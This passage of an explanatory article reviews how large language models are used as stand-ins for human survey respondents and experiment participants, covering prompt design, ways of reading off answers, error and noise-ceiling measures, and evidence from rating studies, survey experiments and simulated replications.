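# Large language models as substitutes for human judgements: how they are prompted, calibrated with few human labels, and where the substitution fails

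## What a model is asked to predict, and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of text and produces text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since 2022, researchers and companies have used them as stand-ins for people. They ask a model how a thousand adults would vote, or how fair those adults would find a price rise, instead of asking the adults themselves. The model's answer, rating or distribution of answers is a *model prediction*. They check it against *human labels*, each of which is one real person's answer to the same question.

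A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. If "come" is changed to "eat", "bananas" becomes more likely than "home". To write a sentence, the program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

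A model can predict answers to a survey question in the same way. The researcher writes a text that describes a person, states the question and stops where the answer would begin, then reads the model's probability for each permitted answer. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) calculates the predicted share of each answer by dividing its probability by the summed probabilities of all the permitted answers. That share equals the fraction of simulated participants who would choose the answer if the researcher repeated the simulation endlessly, so a single query replaces many.

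This makes predictions cheap. Argyle and colleagues paid $75 for 15,626 queries, or about half a cent per simulated voter, at 2022 prices. Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, puts the cost of a four-week survey of real people at $20,000.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) gives two reasons why a model's answers might resemble people's. The training text contains a great deal of writing in which people discuss what to buy, how to bargain or whether to take a job, and it contains most of published social science. Because it has been trained on published studies, however, a model may repeat the result of a famous experiment, so agreement with a well-known study is weaker evidence that the model can predict people's answers than agreement with a new one.

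### Where the idea came from

The method dates from three papers that circulated between August 2022 and January 2023, the first two of which were published in print in 2023. Argyle and colleagues, at Brigham Young University, used data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey. For each of thousands of real participants, they wrote a short first-person description that included race, age, party and church attendance. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. They named this method "silicon sampling", and the resulting set of simulated respondents is a *silicon sample*.

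The real survey had a specific job in this design. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model's unprompted answers describe nobody in particular. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix of backgrounds B from the survey and only the votes V from the model:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over the backgrounds in the survey.

The correction works only if the model has the conditional part, P(V | B), about right. For 2012 it gave Mitt Romney an average probability of 0.391, against 0.404 among the human respondents. For 2020 it gave Donald Trump 0.472 against 0.412, which would be a large miss for a poll. Results of this kind also depend on how the researcher sets up the simulation. When *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reran another of the paper's analyses under different configurations, the correlation with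 the human pattern ranged from .23 to .84. (A correlation, written r, is 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.)

Whereas Argyle and colleagues had simulated surveys, Aher and colleagues simulated experiments. In what they call a Turing Experiment, a program runs a group of invented participants, distinguished by title and surname, through a study such as Stanley Milgram's on obedience. Horton, an economist, proposed treating the model as *Homo silicus*, a counterpart to the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. The researcher gives the model preferences and information, puts it in a scenario and observes what it does. Horton and colleagues treat the results as a guide to which human studies are worth running, and hold that they still need to be confirmed with people.

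### Four things to predict

One of Horton's scenarios, borrowed from a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, shows how many different questions hide behind "how would people answer?". A hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, and respondents rate this on four steps from very unfair to completely fair. A researcher might want any of the following from a model:

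- the average rating of the price rise;
- the distribution of answers in a group, that is, the share of respondents who choose each step;
- the treatment effect of a steeper rise, meaning the change in the average rating when the new price is $40 instead of $20;
- the rating that one particular respondent gave.

Accuracy on one of these does not guarantee accuracy on the others. An average in the middle of the scale is consistent with a public in which everyone is lukewarm and with one split between the two ends. A correct distribution, in turn, does not show who holds which view. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) illustrate this in *Item-Mean Surrogates* with a thought experiment in which the individual predictions for one question are shuffled among the respondents. The average and the distribution stay the same, but the predictions no longer carry any information about individuals.

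Most of the published evidence concerns averages. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used model predictions of people's answers. They found that 35 checked only average answers, 11 checked distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

### Error, bias and spread

Suppose people rate five items on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model predicts the average rating of each.

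| Item | Human mean | Model prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.50 | +1.50 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.75 | +1.25 |
| C | 3.0 | 4.00 | +1.00 |
| D | 3.5 | 4.25 | +0.75 |
| E | 4.0 | 4.50 | +0.50 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1. The predictions rise by 0.25 for every 0.5 rise in the human means, and correlation doesn't depend on the size of these steps or the level at which they start. But every prediction is too high. *Bias*, the average error with its sign kept, is +1.0. *Mean absolute error*, the average size of the errors with their signs dropped, is also 1.0 here because all the errors are positive. The predictions also vary too little. They range from 3.5 to 4.5, while the human means range from 2 to 4, and their standard deviation is half that of the human means.

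Predicting 3 for every item would give a mean absolute error of only 0.6, which is lower than the model's, but it would not show which items people prefer. The model is the better choice for picking the best-liked item, which it does perfectly, but it is poor at estimating how much people like it. Doubling each of the model's predictions and subtracting 5 gives the exact human mean for every item, and a handful of human labels would be enough to discover that rule.

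The *variance* of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. The variance of an estimate describes how much it would change if someone repeated the study with new participants. The average answer of n randomly chosen people is unbiased and has variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. The expected squared error of any estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. A silicon sample can have a million members, which brings the variance close to zero but does not reduce the bias.

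Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, provide a sense of scale. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the average simulated answer missed the average human answer by 0.352 standard deviations. Squared, that is about 0.12σ², which they equate with the error of asking ten people; strictly it is nearer eight. (Some authors use "bias" in another sense. For Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, it means inaccuracy about particular social groups, especially groups that face discrimination.)

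Many papers turn absolute error into a percentage by dividing the mean absolute error by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. The five predictions above would score 75%. Peng and colleagues got 74.8% when they compared simulated individuals with the real ones. Such a percentage means little without two reference points. In this case, random answers scored 62.9% on the same outcomes, and people repeating their own answers to other questions had reached only 81.7%.

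When a model predicts a distribution of answers, the error measure has to cover all the options. *Total variation distance* adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares and halves the sum. If people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over three answers and a model predicts 70, 20 and 10, the distance is 0.20, because a fifth of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the actual split. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing such predictions, converts the distance into a score on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than assigning every option the same share. The basic formula divides the model's distance by the distance for equal shares and gives the model in the example a score of −20. The model ranks the three answers correctly but exaggerates the favourite's lead so much that equal shares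 would have been closer. *SimBench* itself averages the equal-shares distance over each dataset before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence*, another common choice, is also 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models estimated whole distributions for questions from the General Social Survey, a US opinion survey, and their divergence from the human distributions was 0.011 to 0.023. Neither measure accounts for the order of the options, so confusing "very unfair" with "unfair" counts as much as confusing it with "completely fair". *Wasserstein distance* accounts for order by weighting each misplaced share of answers by how far along the scale it would have to move to match the human distribution.

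A treatment effect is a difference between conditions, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. Compressed spread does not cancel out. If items B and D in the table were the two arms of an experiment, the human effect would be 1.0 and the predicted effect 0.5. Researchers usually score these predictions by whether the effect has the right sign and statistical significance, or by correlating predicted and actual effects across many experiments. A model can do well on the first measure just because it produces significant effects too often. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication of 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people.

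### The noise ceiling

Average human ratings are uncertain. If eight people rate an item today and another eight rate it tomorrow, the two averages will differ, and no model can match both. The *noise ceiling* is the best score that any predictor could reach given this uncertainty. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines the ceiling for correlations as the correlation between a perfect predictor and the human ratings.

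The ceiling follows from a short calculation. Treat each rating as the item's true average plus a personal deviation. Averaging n raters divides the variance of the deviations by n, so the share of variance in the observed averages that reflects real differences between items is

Rₙ = Var(true) / (Var(true) + σ²/n).

This share is the *reliability* of the averages, Rₙ. Predictions equal to the true averages would correlate with the observed ones at √Rₙ. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability for n raters from that of a single rater, R₁: Rₙ = nR₁ / (1 + (n − 1)R₁).

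In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantic ratings, a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item for items shown alone and 25 to 29 for items shown in context. The figure of 14 implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.39. At that reliability, a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the human ratings at 0.62 if one person rated each item, 0.87 if five did and 0.95 if fourteen did. Raw correlations from studies with different numbers of raters are therefore not comparable.

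Large surveys have ceilings too. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) puts the average ceiling for differences between societies at .90, so about a fifth of the variance in the surveyed averages was sampling noise. Researchers often divide the observed correlation by the ceiling, so a raw .72 under a ceiling of .90 becomes .80. Anthis and colleagues note that the much-quoted finding that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in treatment effects across 70 experiments is adjusted for measurement error. Such an adjustment estimates the correlation with the true values but doesn't correct for bias or compressed spread.

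A less strict benchmark is the accuracy of a typical human rater, which *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) computes by correlating each rater's answers with the average of all the other raters' answers. A model can beat this benchmark and still be well short of the ceiling, because a single rater's answers reflect personal quirks that a prediction of the average does not.

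### Item-level and individual-level correlation

"Correlation with human answers" can refer to two very different measures. *Item-level correlation* is computed across questions, using one average per question, and is high when the questions that people rate higher also get higher predictions. *Individual-level correlation* is computed across people within one question, and is high when the model predicted higher answers for the people who gave them.

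Suppose fifty people each rate a dozen films, and a program predicts that every person will give each film its average rating. Its item-level correlation is perfect, but it has no individual-level accuracy, because for any one film it makes the same prediction for the people who liked it and the people who didn't.

Real models come close to this program. Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 extensive records of each participant to make it act as that person's *digital twin*, and found an average individual-level correlation of 0.197. Using the same project's data, Ahn and colleagues found an item-level correlation of 0.774 for the 133 questions with ordered scales. Noise in people's answers explains only part of the gap. When participants from the same pool answered a set of questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variance in their deviations from the average persisted, which puts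 the ceiling for an individual-level correlation near 0.78.

A third calculation causes much of the confusion. Some studies correlate each person's answers with the predictions for that person across many questions. The program that knows only averages would also do well on this test, because most people like the popular films better than the unpopular ones. The result can still be mistaken for a measure of individual accuracy, since it compares a person with their own simulation. Peng and colleagues mention this difference in method when they note that an earlier study of digital twins reported a higher correlation than theirs.

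## Writing the prompt and reading an answer from the model

A researcher writes a prompt and then converts the model's output into an answer on the survey's scale. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, began its prompts with a list of a real person's survey answers. One entry pairs the question "How often do you feel full of energy these days?" with the answer "Sometimes". The prompt then tells the model to "try to predict how this same person would answer to the following question", and ends with a new question and its permitted answers.

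### Framing the request

That prompt asks for a prediction about someone, whereas a *persona prompt* tells the model what kind of person to answer as. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the prompts of 47 earlier papers and found three common framings. Some prompts assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some describe the person from outside ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some are written as an interview in which the respondent has already stated her gender and ethnicity and the model continues with her next answer. The prompts gave the demographic facts in ordinary words, as labelled fields, or only through a name such as "Ms. Hernandez".

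Lutz and colleagues tried all nine combinations on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Interviews and names brought the models' answers to 100 US opinion questions closer to those of real demographic groups and reduced stereotypes in the models' self-descriptions. The proposed explanation is that an explicit label evokes whatever the training text associates with the group, while a name does so less directly. The smallest of the five models did best. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) prompted models to act as a political scientist predicting each person's answer, and found that larger models were generally better. Size alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do.

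A single prompt can also ask a model to simulate a whole group. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) told models to imagine being a population of cybersecurity experts and to number each expert's answers. This saves queries, but the simulated experts are not independent, because the model conditions each expert's answers on the previous ones. The simulated answers varied less than the real experts' answers, although the study's individual comparison included only six real experts.

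### Information about the person

A prompt may contain no personal information, in which case the model answers as an unspecified respondent. More often it contains a few demographic facts, as in Argyle and colleagues' voter descriptions. Garzón and colleagues, whose lead author works for the insurer AXA, tested how much a longer profile adds. They simulated 5,461 people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, drawn from SHARE, a European survey of health, ageing and retirement. They simulated each person twice, first with a prompt that gave seven facts: country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status. The second prompt added the rest of the person's survey answers, for a total of about 175 items. Because SHARE's privacy rules ruled out cloud services, the team ran a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen 3 14B, on its own machines.

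Across 15 questions, the average total variation distance from the human answers fell from 0.422 with short demographic profiles to 0.280 with longer profiles containing survey answers, and 12 of the 15 distributions moved closer to the human ones. When people were asked how likely they were to be working full-time after 63, their answers clustered near the two ends of the scale, but the simulations from demographic profiles clustered in the middle. On this question, the simulated answers correlated with individuals' own answers at 0.08 with the short profiles and 0.28 with the longer ones. A conventional statistical model trained on SHARE answers to the same question reached 0.44.

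Longer profiles also made the simulated people less expert, and so more realistic. The demographic simulations almost always answered correctly that €2,000 would grow to €2,420 in two years at 10% interest. The simulations with survey answers made a few of the mistakes that people make, such as forgetting the interest on the interest, but still far fewer than people do.

Two features of the study may make the longer profile look better than it is. First, the researchers removed only the target question from each profile, so closely related questions stayed in. Second, they tried to reproduce an earlier US study in which saving for retirement depended on combinations of financial knowledge, risk tolerance and attention to the future. Only the simulations with survey answers produced statistically significant combined effects, which the paper counts in their favour. But the combined effect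 of risk tolerance and attention to the future had the opposite sign from the original (−0.09 against 0.13), and another significant effect was absent from the human data.

Interviews give the model even more detail. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave the model interview transcripts, in which people talked freely about themselves, instead of lists of fixed-choice answers.

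Models tend to rely too heavily on whatever the profile contains. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from participants in the European Social Survey and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. Among the real participants, the attributes in the profile accounted for 19% of the variance in answers. In the simulations, the same attributes produced variation equal to 62% of the human variance with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When Suchecki and Florès left it out, the next most influential attribute took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Simulated answers therefore depend heavily on which attributes are included in the profile.

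### Four ways to read off an answer

**Sampling.** The simplest method is to let the model write an answer, which can differ from one run to the next. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Repeating the prompt produces a distribution of answers, but it poorly matches the distribution among people who fit the profile in the prompt. Suchecki and Florès found that the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation that the profile leaves unexplained among real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave a questionnaire to the same 30 simulated respondents 20 times with each of 31 models. On a measure of consistency where 1 means perfect repetition, the median model scored 0.87, and 23 models matched or beat the published figure of 0.78 for people. When a model is highly consistent, one run is enough to learn what it will answer,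 but people may still answer differently.

Researchers who repeat a prompt often combine the runs. Giarimpampa and colleagues took ten samples and kept the most frequent answer, or the median for ratings. This makes the estimate of a typical answer more stable but discards what little spread there was.

**Token probabilities.** Researchers can read the probability of each permitted answer from the model, as Aher and colleagues did, instead of running the prompt repeatedly. This can be difficult in practice because some providers reveal only the most probable tokens, and a model may begin with "My answer is" where the researcher expects a candidate's name.

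A more serious problem is that a model's token probabilities can be far from the probabilities stated in the prompt. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found this when it told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked for a flip. The models came much closer when asked for a sequence of 30 flips or for the probabilities in writing.

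GPT-4's token probabilities also matched human answers poorly on opinion surveys and book preferences. Their average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.550, worse than the 0.363 for giving every option an equal share. The distance fell to 0.278 when the model wrote a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and to 0.229 when it wrote out percentages. Token probabilities probably did worse because developers train chat models on human ratings of their replies, which tends to concentrate probability on a few answers. The GPT-3 model that Argyle and colleagues used had not gone through this training, so their success with token probabilities does not carry over to its successors.

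To get a **stated distribution**, the prompt asks the model to write a percentage for each option. If a study needs individual answers, the researcher can draw them from these percentages with a random number generator. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of obtaining answers in 32 million simulated responses, using ten open-weight models and four political surveys from the US and Germany. For groups of respondents, stated distributions came closest to the human answers on three of the four surveys. For individuals, the best method on three of the four surveys was *restricted choice*, in which the software blocks any output except a valid option.

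Token probabilities did badly on both counts and were also unstable. The researchers relabelled the options with letters and reversed their order, then measured how well the answers agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 with restricted choice.

**Free text.** The model replies in its own words, and a second step converts the reply into one of the permitted answers. Ahnert and colleagues had the model classify its own reply. This did better than token probabilities in most cases but generally no better than restricted choice, and it took far more computing. The method has attracted the most interest in market research, where ratings given directly as numbers have an obvious defect.

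### Why a single number lands in the middle

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. In each, 150 to 400 Americans, 9,300 in all, had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy the product. The researchers gave the same people's demographic profiles to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, and asked for the rating as a number. The models usually answered 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people had answered 4 or 5.

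Part of the explanation is statistical. The variance of people's answers splits into two terms:

Var(answers) = Var(average answer of each profile) + average variance within profiles.

A model that gives each profile that profile's average answer reproduces only the first term. In Suchecki and Florès's data, that term was 19% of the total variance, so the model's answers would have a standard deviation only 44% as large as the human one. The answers would vary too little as a set, even though each would be a sensible guess about its person.

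This does not explain why the answers centre on 3 when people average 4. In *How Colgate Replaced a $50k Survey with 8 Prompts*, by hugobowne, Thomas Wiecki, the founder of PyMC Labs, suggests that models avoid conflict and so give a "middle of the road" answer. The article compares this with how models pick 7 much too often when asked for a number from 1 to 10. Both are observations about how models behave, and the study did not test a cause. When Maier and colleagues told the models to use the top of the scale, the distributions improved somewhat, but the models became worse at distinguishing popular products from unpopular ones.

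Asking the model for a single digit also loses nuance, because a reply such as "I'd probably buy it" could be a 4 or a 5 and the model can give only one of them.

### Semantic similarity rating

Maier and colleagues' *semantic similarity rating* keeps the model's free-text reply and measures how close it is in meaning to a set of prewritten statements.

1. The model receives a demographic profile and a picture of the product concept, and replies briefly in words to the question of how likely it is to buy the product.
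2. An embedding model, a program that turns text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, processes the reply.
3. The same program processes five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. They run from a statement that a purchase is unlikely to one that it is likely.
4. The researcher computes the cosine similarity between the reply and each statement. This is a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
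5. The researcher subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and divides each result by their sum, which gives a probability for each rating.

In symbols, with s(r) for the similarity to statement r,

p(r) = (s(r) − s_min) / Σ (s(k) − s_min), summed over the five ratings k.

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.57. Subtracting the lowest, 0.50, from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.07. Dividing these by their sum, 0.25, makes the reply count as 8% of a 2, 24% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 28% of a 5, with an average of 3.88. Without the subtraction, each rating would get between 18% and 22%, because embedding models place even opposite statements about buying a product close together. The study repeated the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results, then averaged over all the simulated consumers.

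The table compares this method with asking the model for a single number and with having the same model rate its own reply. "Ranking" is the paper's measure of how well the products' average ratings line up with the human averages. "Distribution" is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative human and simulated distributions, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | GPT-4o, ranking | GPT-4o, distribution | Gemini 2.0 Flash, ranking | Gemini 2.0 Flash, distribution |
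|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Free text, rated by the same model | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

The clear gain from semantic similarity rating is in the distributions. Single numbers already ranked the products well, and they ranked them better than semantic similarity rating did (90% against 83%) when GPT-4o received a written description of the product instead of a picture.

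#### What the 90% means

The study became known for reaching 90% of human test–retest reliability. To calculate this figure, Maier and colleagues randomly split each survey's participants in half and correlated the products' average ratings in one half with those in the other. They then correlated one human half with a simulated panel of the same size, repeated this 2,000 times, and divided the average human–model correlation by the average human–human one. The simulated panel predicted a human panel's ranking of products about 90% as well as a second human panel would. The plain human–model correlation across the 57 products was 0.72.

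The noise ceiling on this measure is above 100%. Both human halves contain sampling noise, so a predictor that gave the true averages would match either half better than the other half does. If the two halves correlated at 0.70, this predictor would correlate with either half at √0.70, or 0.84, and would score 120%.

The figure also doesn't measure how well the simulated ratings predict sales, because the surveys recorded what people said they would buy and the study has no data on purchases. The simulated consumers' average ratings differed more from product to product than the human averages did. Maier and colleagues take this as a sign that models are less prone than survey participants to rate everything favourably, but only sales data could show whether the harsher ratings predict purchases better.

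All the authors worked for Colgate-Palmolive or PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy. PyMC Labs used the study to advertise an online demonstration of the "Synthetic Consumers Platform" it sells, and there described the study's ranking measure as "up to 90% accuracy".

#### How far the method carries over

Simulated answers can look more like real survey data yet contain much less information about the products. When the researchers left out the demographic profiles, Gemini rated nearly everything 4 or 5, as people do, and the distribution score rose to 0.91. But the ranking score fell from 92% to 50%, using the best set of reference statements in each case. Even with profiles, the simulated consumers reproduced the effects of age and income fairly well, but did not consistently reproduce those of gender, region or ethnicity.

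Some of the spread in the distributions comes from the conversion, which divides each reply among several ratings. A panel of consumers who all wrote the same sentence would still appear to disagree, so a realistic spread is weak evidence that the model has captured real differences between people.

The wording of the reference statements also matters. Maier and colleagues tuned theirs by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the reported scores are probably somewhat better than a new user would get. They tried one other question, about how relevant the product was, with newly written statements. On that question, Gemini's ranking score was 82%, below the 91% it reached by rating its own replies.

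Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested only the conversion step, using a modified version of the method and replies whose correct rating was set in advance. In a pilot with 17 replies, statements in everyday language gave the right rating 29 percentage points more often than statements in formal survey language. On a larger set of 69 replies, the method gave exactly the right rating in 65% to 77% of cases, depending on the embedding model. Claude and GPT-4o, which read the replies and rated them directly, were right in 87% and 83% of cases. Vera Pichardo still prefers the embedding method, because a model's ratings of its own text are not independent, and interprets the unusually small spread of the language models' errors as a sign of bias. But a more accurate rater would also have a small spread of errors, and GPT-4o showed nearly the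 same pattern when it rated text that Claude had written.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which helps with mathematics and logic. For survey answers, Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Moon, Kim and colleagues found in *Beyond Averages* (June 2026) that reasoning first made the answers less like those of humans.

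Moon and colleagues used ten models to simulate the shoppers in an unpublished 2010 experiment, which is unlikely to have been in their training data. In the experiment, 52 Koreans in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift for one of three brands. They said whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. Moon and colleagues varied whether the model reasoned before answering, whether the shopper's profile was in prose or in JSON (a format of labelled fields), and whether the shop was shown as text, an image or both.

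In this experiment, "reasoning" meant that the model first wrote down background assumptions about the shopper, without choosing a brand or a quantity. The researchers then inserted this text into the prompts for all 12 promotions, and the model's answers matched the human ones less closely. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distributions rose from 0.264 without the text to 0.286 when the model wrote its assumptions freely and 0.290 when it followed a set structure. The correlation with the human pattern across promotions fell from 0.759 to 0.722 and 0.692. Moon and colleagues suspect that the written assumptions commit the model to one account of the shopper and so narrow its answers. Since the same text preceded every answer, the result may not hold for models that reason separately about each question.

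The paper describes reasoning as the largest of the three effects, but its figures show a larger effect for the format of the profile, with a divergence of 0.237 for JSON and 0.283 for prose. That comparison is also uncertain, because the average is 0.260 across the two formats and 0.280 across the three reasoning settings, and these would be equal in a balanced experiment. Adding images made little difference.

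None of these adjustments fixed the predictions of how many packs people would buy. The best model's distributions were more than twice as far from the human ones as a baseline that used the same pooled human answers for every promotion.

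## How closely predictions match ratings, polls and experiments

Models' predictions of average responses match people's actual averages most closely when the items differ widely from one another, or when the model is predicting a difference between two conditions. The match is worst for the level of opinion about something new. The evidence comes from ratings of written scenarios, experiments and opinion polls.

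### Ratings of moral scenarios

*Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023) reported an early and much-quoted result on moral judgement. Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, rate the behaviour in 464 short scenarios that people had rated in earlier studies. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95, well above the 0.774 that Ahn and colleagues found across survey questions and the 0.72 that Maier and colleagues found across personal care products.

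The variety of the scenarios probably helps explain the figure. If a collection includes acts that nearly everyone condemns and acts that hardly anyone minds, a model that can tell these apart will score well. If the human averages have a standard deviation of 2 points and the model's errors are unrelated to them, with a standard deviation of 0.65, the correlation is 0.95. When the averages have a standard deviation of only 0.5, errors of the same size lower the correlation to 0.61. Many studies examine such small differences, for example between two versions of the same case.

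In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder and colleagues reworded moral scenarios slightly, but in ways that changed their meaning. For example, changing one letter turns cutting off an old man's beard to shame him into cutting it off to shave him, which is not cruel. People's ratings changed with the meaning, but the models' ratings barely changed. The problem also affected Centaur, a model that had been further trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

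If a model rates two sentences alike because they share most of their words, much of its high correlation on the original scenarios may arise because those scenarios resemble familiar text. The test was deliberately hard, though. Few items in an ordinary study are one word away from an item with the opposite meaning, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The result matters most for researchers who want to compare versions of a single text, because they need the model to respond to this kind of change.

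### Treatment effects in survey experiments

Experiments also compare versions of a text, but the versions usually differ by much more than a word. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, *Nature*, July 2026) provides a strong test of the claim in its title. It collects 70 survey experiments from the United States, in which researchers randomly assigned respondents to see different material and then asked them all the same questions. The experiments had nationally representative samples, with 119,330 participants in total, and yielded 469 treatment effects. They were also preregistered, meaning that the researchers had filed their plans in advance, which leaves less room for reporting only the analyses that worked.

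The team prompted GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each experiment's material. They compared the simulated answers across conditions, as they would with human answers, to obtain a predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones. An earlier draft, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. A correlation of 0.85 means the predictions account for 72% of the variance in the measured effects, before any adjustment for noise in the human data.

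#### Memory of published results

GPT-4's training data might have included reports of these experiments. To check, the team separately analysed studies that had not been published or posted online before the training data ended. The correlation stayed high, and in Hewitt and colleagues' draft it was 0.90 for unpublished studies, slightly higher than for the whole archive. The difference is more likely to reflect a different mix of studies than any advantage from the results being absent from the training data.

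A model cannot recall the results of an unpublished experiment, but the experiment can still resemble earlier ones. For instance, many studies have tested messages about immigration, and a model may predict the results of a new one well because it has learned which kinds of message usually work. Such predictions are still useful to someone planning that kind of study, but they would be less help with an experiment unlike any before it.

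Open-weight models also did well in the *Nature* study, so the result does not depend on one company's product. More recent evidence covers trials outside surveys. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht's blog post *Frontiers in Making up People* (argmin, 2026) describes work by the economist Eva Vivalt on randomised trials that researchers had registered with the American Economic Association and published in 2026. Recht, who is otherwise sceptical of silicon samples, writes that models predicted the outcomes with "surprising accuracy".

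#### Comparison with human forecasters

In the *Nature* study, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results, about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Pooled forecasts average many people's guesses about each result, so individual errors partly cancel out and the average is more accurate than a typical forecaster.

In a smaller test, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 119 experts at forecasting the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual effect sizes was 0.89 for GPT-4's combined forecasts and 0.87 for the experts'. It was only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous version from the same developer, even though that model had done so well on moral scenarios.

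GPT-4 predicted the order of effects much more accurately than their size. In the *Nature* study, its predicted effects were systematically too large, an error that a correlation does not measure. Human forecasters also overestimated treatment effects on average in *Forecasting Social Science*, for which DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Their average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual results.

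#### Megastudies

The team also assembled a second archive of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many treatments at once, usually against the same outcome. GPT-4's correlations were lower on this archive but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The range of effects may again partly explain the lower correlations in megastudies. An archive of separate experiments mixes strong and weak manipulations on many topics, while the treatments in a megastudy are often rival attempts to achieve one thing, such as getting people to exercise more, and their effects can be similar. Governments and companies often have to choose the best of several similar treatments, which is harder than telling a strong manipulation from a weak one. Since experts found the megastudies hard too, the lower correlations may have more to do with the task than with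 the model.

### Simulated replications and false positives

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran published studies with GPT-4 in place of the participants, rather than predicting effect sizes, and checked whether the original conclusions held. They randomly picked ten suitable articles published between 2015 and 2024 from each of five leading psychology and management journals, for a total of 154 experiments. They included only experiments built around a written or pictured scenario, and left out studies that needed physical behaviour, group interaction, participants' own memories or measurements over time.

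In each prompt, the team told the model to imagine being a human participant in an experiment, presented the scenario and specified a fixed format for the answers. They simulated 1.5 times as many participants as the original study had, for 82,870 records in all, and ran the original statistical analysis on them. They counted an effect as replicated if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original effect.

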